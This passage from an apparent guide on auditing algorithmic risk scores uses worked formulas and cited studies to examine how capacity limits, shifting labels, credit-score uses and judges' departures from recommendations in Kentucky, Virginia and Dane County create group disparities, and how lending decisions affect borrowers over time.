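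The log should also record which offices use the score. According to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, government inspectors found that ICE had skipped the assessment for 33% of the people it detained in fiscal year 2023. The New York and Newark offices assessed everyone, while Denver assessed about a quarter. The office that had overseen the process disbanded in January 2017, and ICE never reassigned its duties. ICE also kept poor records of overrides. The inspectors sampled 266 cases in which officials released someone against the software's advice, and 71% lacked a sufficient explanation.

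Changes in the law can alter what a recommendation leads to even if the software stays the same. People whom ICE held without bond could often ask an immigration judge to grant it. *ICE Is Denying People Bond to Keep Them Locked Up* (Bryant, 2025) describes a policy, announced by the government on July 8, 2025, that stops judges from granting bond to detainees who entered the country without documentation. For those people, a "detain" recommendation then meant something close to detention until their case ended. *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory detention policy* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the Court has agreed to consider whether the government can detain immigrants without access to bond hearings.

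### When the number of places sets the threshold

Some institutions give a set number of places to the people with the highest scores instead of using a fixed threshold. Suppose a practice has enough nurses for 100 patients, and exactly 100 patients score 30% or more. Ruth scores 30% and gets the final place. A year later, 200 patients score above 30%, and Ruth doesn't get a place, although her health, her score and the written rule haven't changed.

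Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, express such a rule as a formula. Let C be the share of people the institution can afford to help, and t(C) the lowest threshold that keeps the number helped within that limit. Let t* be the threshold the institution would choose if it had unlimited places, after weighing missed cases, false alarms and differences in true positive rates between groups. The threshold it actually uses is

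t = max(t(C), t*).

When places are scarce, t(C) is the higher of the two, and the institution's views on fairness have no effect on the threshold. This happened in more than 80% of the configurations the researchers tested. They used benchmark datasets and chose the limits themselves, so the figure does not show how often it happens in real services.

A shortage can affect groups unequally, and which group loses depends on the size of the shortage. The health board's 2,000 patients included 200 with thin records, who all scored 50%, and 200 with full records, half of whom scored 30% and half 70%. With 400 places, all 400 of these patients get visits. With 300, Ruth and the 99 others with full records who score 30% lose out. With 100, every patient with a thin record loses out as well. With 200, the board has to choose 100 of the 200 patients who score 50%, so the log must include how it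 breaks the tie. For each period and site, the auditor should record the number of places, the number of people competing for them and the lowest score among those who received help.

In the US, doctors rank patients waiting for a liver transplant by MELD, a score calculated from blood tests that measures how severe their liver disease is. Until February 2020, the rules offered livers first within local and regional boundaries. *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists* describes how the typical MELD score at transplant differed across the country's 11 regions, so a patient could be sick enough for a transplant in one region but not in another. The new rules offer livers within circles around the donor's hospital, starting with the sickest patients.

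In *Changing Dynamics in Liver Allocation*, Fang, Nadella and colleagues (2025) compared the three years before and after the change. The average MELD score of recipients rose from 23.1 to 24.7, and the median rose in every region. Black patients' share of transplants fell from 8.5% to 7.4%, while Hispanic patients' share rose from 16.1% to 17.7%. The study did not adjust for other changes over those years, so the new rules may not explain these shifts. An auditor would also need to know how many patients from each group were waiting at each score.

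For liver cancer patients, capacity affected the score itself. From 2019, they received a priority score three points below the median MELD score at their own transplant center. Patients with similar needs at neighboring centers could therefore get different scores, according to *Hepatocellular Carcinoma, Alpha Fetoprotein, and Liver Allocation for Transplantation*. In June 2022, the rules switched to the median around the donor's hospital.

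### One label, different risks

Labels such as "high risk" hide these differences because they seem to mean the same thing everywhere. PRISM's second-highest level, for example, covered risks from about 7% to 60%. ICE's "high" public safety risk began at 12 points in 2012 and at 9 points from 2014, and its "high" flight risk began at 2 points, then 3, then 9. Because these are point totals, an officer cannot tell from the label how likely anyone is to abscond or commit a crime.

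"Prime" credit has no single definition. The Federal Reserve researchers who studied pandemic credit scores used the term for scores of 720 or more, but Bove (2026), in *Gen Z's credit scores are cratering*, uses it for the high 600s and low 700s. Someone who scores 700 is near prime under the first definition and prime under the second.

The same score can also lead to different help in different places. Many US communities use a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to decide what housing to offer homeless people. The Arizona Department of Housing's *Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT) Scoring Recommendations* (2017) and the policy in Napa, California, set these ranges for single adults and for clients in general, respectively:

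| Score | Arizona | Napa |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Rapid re-housing | Diversion |
| 8 | Permanent supportive housing | Rapid re-housing |
| 10 | Permanent supportive housing | Permanent supportive housing, with rapid re-housing as a bridge if appropriate |

Rapid re-housing is temporary help with rent, while permanent supportive housing is a lasting home with services, so a two-point difference in score can greatly change the help a person gets. Petry, Hsu and colleagues (2021) found that communities appeared to follow the scoring guidelines when they matched people to housing. The score is still in use. TX BoS CoC (2025), a Texas homelessness network, adopted rules for some of its projects that match single adults who score 4 to 7 with rapid re-housing.

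*CES Racial Equity Analysis 2019* (2019) notes concerns about the limited evidence for the score's validity, and anecdotal reports that such assessments put White people ahead of Black and Indigenous people. These reports cannot establish a bias, but an auditor can use them to decide which groups to compare.

For every label at each site and in each period, an auditor should therefore log the range of scores the label covered, the share of people in each group who went on to have the outcome, and the action that followed.

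### Credit scores outside lending

Lenders use credit records to predict whether people will repay loans, but landlords use them to predict who will pay the rent, insurers to predict who will make claims, and employers to predict who will do the job well and honestly. Each of these uses needs its own entry in the log, with its own outcome, cutoff and evidence.

Bove reports that many landlords require a score of at least 650 to consider an application. About 2 million people who fell behind on student loans in 2025 saw their scores drop from an average of 680 to 580. A typical borrower in this group would no longer meet that minimum, even with a perfect record of paying rent. Bad marks usually stay on a credit file for seven years, so a payment missed at 23 can still hurt a rental application at 29.

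Young people are more exposed to such changes. Between 2024 and 2025, 14.4% of people aged 18 to 29 lost 50 points or more, compared with about 10% of Americans overall. If the same shares applied to renters who started at 680, at least 144 of every 1,000 young renters would have fallen below the landlords' cutoff, compared with about 100 of every 1,000 renters of all ages. The burden may also differ by race, because student loans are more common in mostly Black areas. Testing this would require rental applications linked to applicants' self-reported race.

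These figures show who loses access to housing, but not whether the people refused would have been bad tenants. Bove cites no evidence that missed rent becomes much more common below 650. A landlord could start to test this by comparing rent payments at each score, separately for tenants with and without student loans. But a landlord who refuses everybody below 650 has the same selective-labels problem as a lender. They would have to accept some of these applicants or get data from landlords who do.

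An insurer can check credit records against its customers' claims, and should compare claims across groups among customers with equal scores. Employers have a harder task, because job performance is difficult to measure and theft is rare enough that even a large company may see few cases in each group. Evidence that a score predicts loan defaults does not show that it predicts performance or theft, since someone may default after a layoff or a medical bill, neither of which makes that person a worse employee.

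## Measuring whether decision-makers treat equal scores equally

Decision-makers may follow the same written rule more often for one group than for another. Suppose doctors cancel nurse visits for 5% of qualifying patients with full records and 20% of those with thin ones. Among patients who qualify, those with thin records are then less likely to get the visits, even though the threshold is the same for everyone.

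To detect this, an auditor compares the decisions that people in each group receive at the same score. With D for the decision, S for the score and A for the group, the gap at a score s is

P(D = 1 | S = s, A = 0) − P(D = 1 | S = s, A = 1).

The auditor calculates this gap before and after each change in the rules, since a gap that was already there cannot be a result of the change. The auditor then checks whether the gap arises within decision-makers, because the same official treats the two groups differently, or between them, because the officials who see more of one group are stricter with everybody.

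Testing whether decision-makers treat equal scores equally requires no outcome data, but equal treatment is fair only if the score means the same thing in both groups. Under the hospital cost algorithm, for example, treating equal scores equally would have given Black patients too little help.

### Kentucky's recommendation against money bail

After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge decides whether the defendant must pay to get out of jail before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man whose bail a judge set at $7,500 in 2018. He could not pay and spent 83 days in jail.

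Judges usually make this decision by phone, in a few minutes, after a pretrial officer, who works for the court, describes the defendant and the alleged offense. In 2011, the officers also had a risk score from a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a prior felony conviction added one. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer could tell the judge the level but not the number of points.

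On June 8, 2011, a new state law began to recommend no money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for people at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation with a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk". Officers calculated the score exactly as before, so the law changed only the action attached to it. Following the recommendation would have been a large change for judges, because about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk but judges had been setting no money bail in only 32%.

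Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, measured how judges responded, using 142,089 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Albright calls a decision without money bail "lenient". A simple comparison of lenient decisions before and after the law could mislead, because judges might have become more lenient anyway. Albright therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among high-risk defendants, who got no new recommendation. If lenient decisions rose from 30% to 50% below the cutoff and from 15% to 20% above it, the estimated effect of the law would be

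(50 − 30) − (20 − 15) = 15 percentage points.

The method assumes that, without the law, the rates above and below the cutoff would have changed by the same amount. They had moved together in the months before June, but that record is short because Kentucky had changed the checklist in March and Albright used only cases scored with the new version.

Albright then made a separate estimate for each race, holding constant the exact score, the charge, the judge, the county and other details of the case.

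| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 119,427 | 22,662 |
| Lenient decisions before the law | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Estimated effect of the law | +17.5 points | +9.4 points |

Subtracting one effect from the other gives a triple difference of about 8 points. This removes the influence of anything else that changed for Black defendants in June 2011 and affected those above and below the cutoff equally. Before the law, Black and white defendants with the same score got lenient bail about equally often, and at a few scores Black defendants got it more often. Afterward, white defendants consistently got it more often at the scores that qualified for the recommendation. Above the cutoff, there was no consistent gap in either period.

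The scores account for part of the overall gap, since Black defendants averaged 6.4 points and white defendants 5.3. If every decision had followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. They were actually 9.3 percentage points less likely. An auditor who applied the written rule to everyone's score would have found only about a third of the gap.

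### Gaps within judges and between them

A gap in decisions between Black and white defendants with equal scores does not prove that any judge treats the two groups differently. Suppose two judges handle 200 defendants who all have the same score.

| | White defendants released | Black defendants released |
|---|---|---|
| First judge | 54 of 90 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Second judge | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
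| Both judges | 74 of 140 (52.9%) | 26 of 60 (43.3%) |

Each judge releases Black and white defendants at the same rate, but white defendants are 9.5 percentage points more likely to be released overall. The whole gap exists because the stricter judge sees most of the Black defendants.

A formula separates the two sources. For each judge j, let wⱼ be the share of all white defendants who come before that judge, and bⱼ the share of all Black defendants. Let Wⱼ and Bⱼ be the judge's release rates for white and Black defendants. Then

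overall gap = Σ bⱼ(Wⱼ − Bⱼ) + Σ (wⱼ − bⱼ)Wⱼ.

In the table, the gap within judges (the first sum) is zero, and the gap between judges (the second sum) is 9.5 points.

Now suppose the second judge releases 25 of the white defendants and 15 of the Black ones. That judge's overall release rate is still 40%, but the gap in the whole court grows to 21.4 points, of which 16.7 arise within judges. The formula weights each judge's gap by the share of the court's Black defendants that the judge sees. Weighting by the share of white defendants is equally legitimate, but then only 7.1 points arise within judges, because the second judge sees 83% of the Black defendants and 36% of the white ones. An auditor should report both versions.

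Albright did a similar calculation for Kentucky, letting each judge's response to the law vary in order to compare Black and white defendants who faced the same judge. The triple difference shrank from 8.0 points to 1.7, or to 2.4 when the response varied by county instead. Most of the racial difference therefore seems to have come from judges who saw more Black defendants and responded less to the recommendation. But the 1.7-point estimate is imprecise. The data are consistent with anything from a gap of about 9 points in favor of white defendants to one of about 5 points in favor of Black defendants, so they do not rule out unequal treatment by individual judges.

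Differences between judges suggest the same thing. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants were Black, while in a few more than 30% were. Among 114 judges with at least 50 bail decisions both before and after the law, those whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher responded to the law 4.1 points less. This relationship is no longer statistically significant once Albright accounts for whether the county is rural, so other differences between urban and rural counties may explain part of it. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar who studied the same law in 2018, also found that the change in racial disparities disappeared once she allowed each court to respond differently to the law.

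Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. Let p be the chance that a released defendant will miss court or be arrested again, and c the harm to the judge's reputation if that happens. Let q be the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and k the harm the judge sees in jailing someone. The judge sets money bail when pc is greater than qk. With p = 20%, c = 3, q = 50% and k = 1, pc is 0.6 and qk is 0.5, so the judge sets money bail. If the judge can say that the legislature recommended release, c might drop to 2. Then pc is 0.4, which is less than qk, and the judge releases the defendant without money bail.

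In a county where the recommendation gives less protection, c might drop only to 2.7. The judge then compares 0.54 with 0.5 and still demands money, whatever the defendant's race. Albright suggests that judges may get less political cover in racially mixed places. The results are consistent with that idea but do not test it directly.

Race may affect decisions even if each judge treats all defendants in their courtroom alike. For example, a judge might ignore the recommendation in every case because most local defendants are Black, and the formula would count the resulting disparity as a gap between judges. Such a gap has the same effect on a defendant who stays in jail as unequal treatment by a single judge.

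The race results come from the March 2024 version of the paper. The April 2025 version, Albright (2025), also titled *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, omits them but keeps the overall finding that lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%. It also gives more attention to the law's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which officers and judges could previously leave out of their calls. Some of the rise may therefore have come from judges hearing the level for the first time.

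To estimate how often judges had used the risk level before the law, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing that boundary changed the rate of lenient decisions by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If every judge used the level after the law, then judges had used it in about 80% of cases before (7.9/9.9). With this correction, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for people near the high-risk cutoff. An auditor can use the same method wherever a label changes at one score and the recommended action changes at another.

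The correction does not settle the race question. If the judges who had been ignoring the level were in mostly white counties, the new requirement would have changed decisions most in those counties, which would explain part of the racial difference.

### Race and age in Virginia sentencing

In July 2002, Virginia began scoring people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses when the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. Anyone with a violent conviction was ineligible. The state set a cutoff to select the lowest-risk quarter, and for them a checkbox on the sentencing form recommended an alternative, such as probation. Judges were free to ignore the recommendation.

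Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) first tested whether the checkbox recommending an alternative to incarceration affected sentencing, by comparing people just on either side of the cutoff. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of the cases where it applied. The overall incarceration rate did not change, because judges became stricter with people who missed the cutoff.

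Across the state, the researchers found no evidence that the score had changed racial disparities, though they could not rule out a relative increase of 12% in Black defendants' sentences. But among the half of judges whose decisions changed most at the cutoff, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants', and their sentences grew by about 17%.

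Part of this increase came from the score, which included employment and marital status. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to qualify for an alternative than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. But judges across the state also treated Black and white defendants with equal scores differently. Among people who missed the cutoff, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to give a Black defendant an alternative than a white defendant with the same score and recommended sentence. Among people who qualified, there was no significant difference.

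Stevenson and Doleac call the rise in these courts a red flag but hesitate to generalize from it, because judges who respond strongly to a score may be unusual in other ways. The estimate for incarceration is also less certain than the estimate for sentence length.

Judges used their discretion to soften the risk score's effect on young defendants. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, more than the nine points for having been in jail or prison five or more times as an adult. But judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare a defendant under 23 than an older one with the same score and recommended sentence. After the state introduced the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to everyone else's. In a simulation where judges followed the score completely, it rose by 15.

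Full compliance would not have removed racial disparities either. In the same simulation, it raised Black defendants' chance of incarceration by 3.7 percentage points relative to white defendants'. This result weakened when the researchers assumed that some people who qualified for an alternative to incarceration would get short jail terms.

In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also conclude that strict adherence to the recommendation would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in courts, reports that the published version still finds that race predicts departures from the recommendation, with longer sentences for Black defendants.

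The same equal-scores test therefore detected two departures from the rule that people may judge very differently. Many courts treat young people as less to blame for their crimes, which is a reason for leniency even when their risk of reoffending is high. No such reason exists for treating Black defendants more harshly. The test doesn't show which departures are acceptable, so the institution has to decide that in advance.

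The auditor also has to repeat the test, because officials' habits change. In the early years, Virginia judges gave an alternative to 45–50% of people who scored as low risk, but later to only 35–40%.

### Experiments with judges

Court records rarely contain everything a judge knew. If Black and white defendants with a score of 13 differ in ways that only the judge could see, the judge may have treated them differently for those reasons and not because of their race. Experiments can remove some of this doubt.

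Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019), in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, asked 340 American judges to sentence fictional defendants. The four versions of the experiment varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the judge saw a risk assessment. The quantity of interest is the effect of the assessment on poor defendants minus its effect on affluent ones (a difference-in-differences). When judges saw the assessment, affluent defendants became less likely to be incarcerated, while poor defendants received harsher sentences (also reported in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*). Judges thus read the assessment differently depending on the defendant's wealth.

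The experiment isolates this effect better than court records could. But the decisions had no real consequences for defendants, and judges may rely more on a detail like poverty when they have only a short description than when they have a full file and the defendant in the room.

Researchers have also run a randomized trial in a working court. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk tool that many US courts use before trial. It gives each defendant one six-level score for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. It does not use race or gender. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes how Dane County, Wisconsin, combined these scores with other considerations into a recommendation on bail. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the trial used these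 numbers to decide, in effect at random, whether the judge would see the PSA. Cases entered the trial over 30 months between 2017 and 2019.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report results for 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendation about 70% of the time. Yet their false positive and false negative rates for new offenses did not differ significantly from those of judges who had not seen it, and this held across race and gender.

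The 70% figure is by itself little evidence that the PSA influenced judges, because their decisions often match its recommendations even when they haven't seen them. If 68% of decisions made without the PSA also matched its recommendations, the PSA changed very few decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) therefore compares the recommendations with judges' decisions in both halves of the trial. An auditor should make this comparison separately for each group, since the PSA could raise agreement for white defendants but not for Black defendants.

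A trial's result also depends on which judges take part. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to the PSA in different ways, and examines how this changes the estimated effect. A county that adopts the PSA after reading about the trial may have judges who respond to it much more or much less strongly than Dane County's.

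Another PSA trial, in four Utah counties, avoids the problem of hidden information. Judges there made the first decision about release from written files, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (2026) reports that the researchers had the same files, so they could observe everything the judge observed. If an auditor finds a racial gap at equal scores in such a setting, it can't be due to how defendants behaved in court. Institutions that decide on paper, as many lenders and benefits offices do, could make the same test possible by keeping the exact file each official saw.

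### How much scores change decisions overall

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessments have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. Besides the Dane County trial, they cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 studies, which found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration. That would lower an incarceration rate of 40% to about 30%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the meta-analysis is weak evidence for an effect of that size. They also cite a survey of 21 articles that found little sign of different effects by race, but it too found few good studies.

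Lenient decisions in Kentucky rose by 50%, a large increase, probably because the law recommended lenient bail in 90% of cases when judges were granting it in about a third. A tool that mostly recommends what officials would have done anyway can change fewer of their decisions. Removing a recommendation may also have a large effect, as the fall in releases from immigration detention suggests.

A small average effect can also hide a larger effect on a particular group. In Virginia, the overall incarceration rate didn't change, but the rate for people under 23 rose relative to the rate for older people.

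### When officials are right to depart from a score

Requiring officials to follow a score could reduce gaps caused by unequal responses to it, but it would also stop them from overriding the errors they sometimes notice. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display incorrect scores for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with corrected ones. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. If the county had required staff to follow every recommendation, more of the software's errors would have affected decisions about families.

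Judges in Dane County also seem to have known something that the PSA did not capture. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the PSA's recommendations alone had a higher false positive rate than judges working without them, so judges who strictly followed the recommendations would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, whose work the review also summarizes, studied 62 bail judges who often overrode an algorithm. Only a minority made better decisions than the algorithm would have. These judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. With so few judges, the evidence about what good judges do differently is only suggestive, but the study does show why an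 auditor should not assume that overrides are all bias or all expertise.

Outcomes can help to tell the two apart. In the health board example, 200 patients with thin records score 50% for untreated risk and qualify for visits. Suppose doctors cancel the visits for 40 of them because they think these patients are healthier than their records suggest. Since nobody visits these 40, their admissions show their untreated risk. If 10 of them (25%) have an emergency admission, the doctors probably saw something that the score didn't reflect. If 20 do, the doctors picked no better than chance, and patients lost visits for no good reason.

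The auditor should repeat this check for patients with full records, comparing their admission rate with the rate their scores predict. Doctors may know long-standing patients well and newly registered ones hardly at all, so their overrides could correct the score for one group and add errors for the other. The recorded reasons for each override can show what the doctors relied on.

Courts can run this check only when a judge releases someone against a recommendation to detain. For people detained against a recommendation to release, the auditor has to estimate the missing outcomes, as Arnold and colleagues did in New York.

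## Measuring what the decisions do to people in each group

Officials can treat people with equal scores equally and still leave one group worse off, because the same decision can affect the groups differently. Suppose a health service has 400 people in each of groups A and B, each with a 30% risk of an emergency admission if no nurse visits. It has enough nurses to visit half of them, and it draws lots within each group to choose whom to visit.

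| Group | Admissions without visits | Admissions with visits | Effect of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 200 (30%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | −15 points |
| B | 60 of 200 (30%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | −5 points |

The scores are accurate and both groups get the same share of visits, but the visits prevent 30 admissions in A and only 10 in B, perhaps because many people in B don't share a language with their nurse. An auditor who checked only scores and decisions would miss this difference.

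With Y¹ and Y⁰ again standing for a person's outcomes with and without treatment, the effect at score s in group a is

E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | S = s, A = a].

If a lottery decided who got visits, the auditor can estimate their effect by subtracting the admission rate of people who got them from the rate of people who didn't. Without a lottery, the auditor has to use weighting or doubly robust estimation, separately for each group. Either way, the auditor should compare people with equal scores, because the average effect in a group depends on how many high-risk people it has. If visits halve everyone's risk, they cut a 70% risk by 35 points but a 10% risk by only five, so a group with more high-risk people will show a larger average effect even if the visits work equally well for both groups.

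Most research on how such effects build up over time is theory or simulation. The main exception below is a large hiring study with field data on what a vendor's models recommended, but not on who got jobs.

### When a loan helps the borrower

A loan tends to raise the credit score of someone who repays it and lower the score of someone who defaults. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a model of lending around this fact. In their simulations, repayment adds 75 points and default costs 150. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change in score is

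75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is positive only when repayment is likelier than two in three.

Suppose a default lowers credit scores by 250 points in one group, perhaps because its members have short credit histories with little else in them. At a 75% chance of repayment, borrowers in the other group gain about 19 points on average, while borrowers in this group lose about 6. They would need a 77% chance of repayment to break even. A bank that approved everyone at 75% would treat equal risks equally and see equal default rates, so it couldn't detect the difference from its own accounts. An auditor could find it by following borrowers' credit files after the loan. Liu and colleagues don't consider this case, since their model gives both groups the same rewards and penalties.

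They show that a fairness rule can harm a group even then. The average change in a group's score is

Δμ = Σ π(x)τ(x)Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) the expected change for a borrower with that score. Take a group of 1,000 applicants in which 100 people have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 have a 70% chance and 700 have a 50% chance. Their expected changes are +52.5, +7.5 and −37.5 points. If the bank lends to the safest applicants first, the group's average score changes as follows:

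| Share of the group approved | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| 10% | +5.25 |
| 30% | +6.75 |
| 48% | 0 |
| 60% | −4.5 |

If the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, it profits only when the chance of repayment is above 80%, so it approves 10% of this group. Suppose it also serves a second group of 4,000 applicants, of whom 60% have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have at most a 70% chance. If the bank must approve both groups at the same rate (demographic parity), its most profitable rate is 60%, because its profits on the larger group outweigh its losses on the smaller one. The smaller group's average score then falls by 4.5 points instead of rising by 5.25.

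A bank that seeks profit without a fairness rule cannot lower a group's average score in this model, as long as a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to be profitable than to raise the borrower's expected score. Here those thresholds are 80% and 67%. Equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates across groups, can also help or harm the disadvantaged group, and can even reduce lending to it.

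Liu and colleagues tested the model on 301,536 credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' average score, while equal opportunity and seeking profit alone did not. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent more cautiously and none of the three lowered that average. The scores and repayment rates came from real people, but the loans and the changes in score were simulated.

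The model leaves out the harm from being refused and covers only one round of lending. It also assumes the bank knows each applicant's chance of repaying. If the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's chances, a rule that makes it lend more to that group is more likely to help. For banks that can predict the effects of their loans, Liu and colleagues suggest raising the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible within a fixed loss of profit. In the example, the bank would then approve 30% of the smaller group. The 200 extra loans would lose it an average of 0.5 each, or 100 in total.

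### When a fairer rule also benefits the lender

A lender that accepts a few more applicants may recover the cost later. Suppose a bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so it breaks even on an applicant whose chance of repayment is five in six. If that applicant repays, and this raises their chance of repaying the next loan to 90%, the second loan is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. If they default, the bank can refuse their next application and lose nothing more. Accepting them is therefore worth 5/6 × 0.4, or about 0.33, in the second round, while refusing them is worth nothing. Accepting someone slightly below the break-even point can pay off in the same way.

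Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, turn this into a general result. Their lender chooses a fairness weight λ between 0 and 1, then sets its cutoffs to minimize

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness.

On the data available before launch, a higher weight on fairness makes decisions fairer but costs the lender more. That trade-off can disappear once loans have changed people's scores. If accepting disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leaves them cheaper to serve than refusing them would, then for any very low weight, some higher weight would do at least as well on both the lender's loss and fairness, and better on one of them.

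The result depends on how the lender defines unfairness. If the lender defines it as the refusal rate of the worst-off group, a higher weight on unfairness never reduces lending to anyone. If the lender defines it as the gap between the groups' refusal rates, the lender can also shrink the gap by refusing more of the better-off group, and may lose good customers. Both sides then benefit only if the lender's gains on the disadvantaged group exceed its losses on the other group, and if the disadvantaged group does not overtake the other.

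The researchers simulated 500,000 applicants using the 2003 credit data, with a default costing 150 points. Measuring unfairness by the worst-off group's refusal rate, they found these minimum weights:

| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weight below which both sides could do better | Cutoff for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
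| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

The cutoff that looked best for the lender before launch was about 655 for Black applicants. The cutoff for white applicants did not change. When the researchers measured unfairness by the gap instead, with repayment worth 75 points, the lender raised the cutoff for white applicants from about 600 to as much as 700. Under this measure, its later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

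These results rest on the strong assumptions that scores move by fixed amounts, refused applicants never improve, and the chance of repayment at each score stays the same within each group. The lender also sets separate cutoffs by race, which the law may forbid. The comparison counts the lender's losses only after scores have changed, so it leaves out losses on the first round of loans. Those losses are tiny for applicants just below the break-even point, but they could be large if the cutoff falls by 100 points.

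Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that a lender can seem to gain because its applicants have become less creditworthy. Suppose a bank judges itself by accuracy and counts refusing someone who would have repaid as an error. When it refuses applicants with a 45% chance of repaying, it is wrong 45% of the time. If it lends to one of them instead and he defaults, his chance of repaying another loan may drop to 20%. Refusing applicants with that chance is wrong only 20% of the time, so the bank's accuracy improves after its loan has harmed him.

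In one simulation, default lowered scores and repayment did not raise them. As the fairness weight rose from zero, accuracy improved while Black applicants' average chance of repaying fell. A lender that counted only profits and losses on its loans saw no such gain. The fairness measure would not have shown the harm either, because it measures refusals rather than what happens to borrowers. An auditor needs a separate measure of how borrowers fared, such as their later scores or missed payments.

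### How people respond to being scored

People may also change their behavior because they know a score matters. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a student's success from the number of books in the family's home. A family that learns this may buy more books, which raises the prediction without making the student more likely to succeed. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. If the student reads the books, however, the higher prediction may turn out to be right.

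An auditor could tell gaming from real improvement by comparing students whose families recently acquired many books with students whose families had owned as many for years. If the students whose families recently acquired the books do worse at equal scores, the score has become easier to game. The auditor should make this comparison within each group, since richer families can buy books more easily.

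People can also lose their reason to do what an institution wants. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who decide whether to comply with a rule before an algorithm classifies them. The stakes, r, are the value to a person of a favorable decision. TPR is the chance of that decision for someone who complies, and FPR is the chance for someone who does not. A person complies when the cost of complying is at most

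r × (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a benefit is worth $1,000, and an agency approves 80% of people who report their income correctly and 30% of those who don't. Reporting correctly raises a person's expected benefit by $500, so people do it if the time and paperwork cost them less than that. If the agency has poor records on group B and approves 60% of those in B who report correctly and 50% of those who don't, reporting correctly raises their expected benefit by only $100. Fewer people in B will report correctly, and the agency's next model will predict lower compliance in B, a difference that the agency's own errors helped cause.

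Penn and Patty use this model to revisit the conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity, which is the sufficiency criterion applied only to favorable decisions. The conflict arises when groups comply at different rates, but if the institution can alter the stakes, it can change how many people comply. Penn and Patty prove that it can always make the two groups' compliance rates equal and meet both criteria, though it may have to attach different consequences to the same decision. Their three examples use different distributions of the cost of compliance:

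| Compliance with no incentive | Stakes that equalize compliance | Compliance afterward |
|---|---|---|
| X 50%, Y 16% | A reward for Y only | 50% in both |
| X 50%, Y 16% | The same reward for both | 84% in both |
| X 50%, Y 84% | The same penalty for both when the decision is favorable | 16% in both |

In the top row, complying has a higher cost throughout group Y, so offering both groups the same reward cannot close the gap. In the middle row, costs vary more within X. A large reward gets most of Y to comply, but some people in X still face costs that exceed it, and the two groups' compliance rates meet at 84%. The bottom row shows that statistical fairness can make things worse, because the institution treats both groups alike and meets both criteria only by discouraging the behavior it was supposed to encourage.

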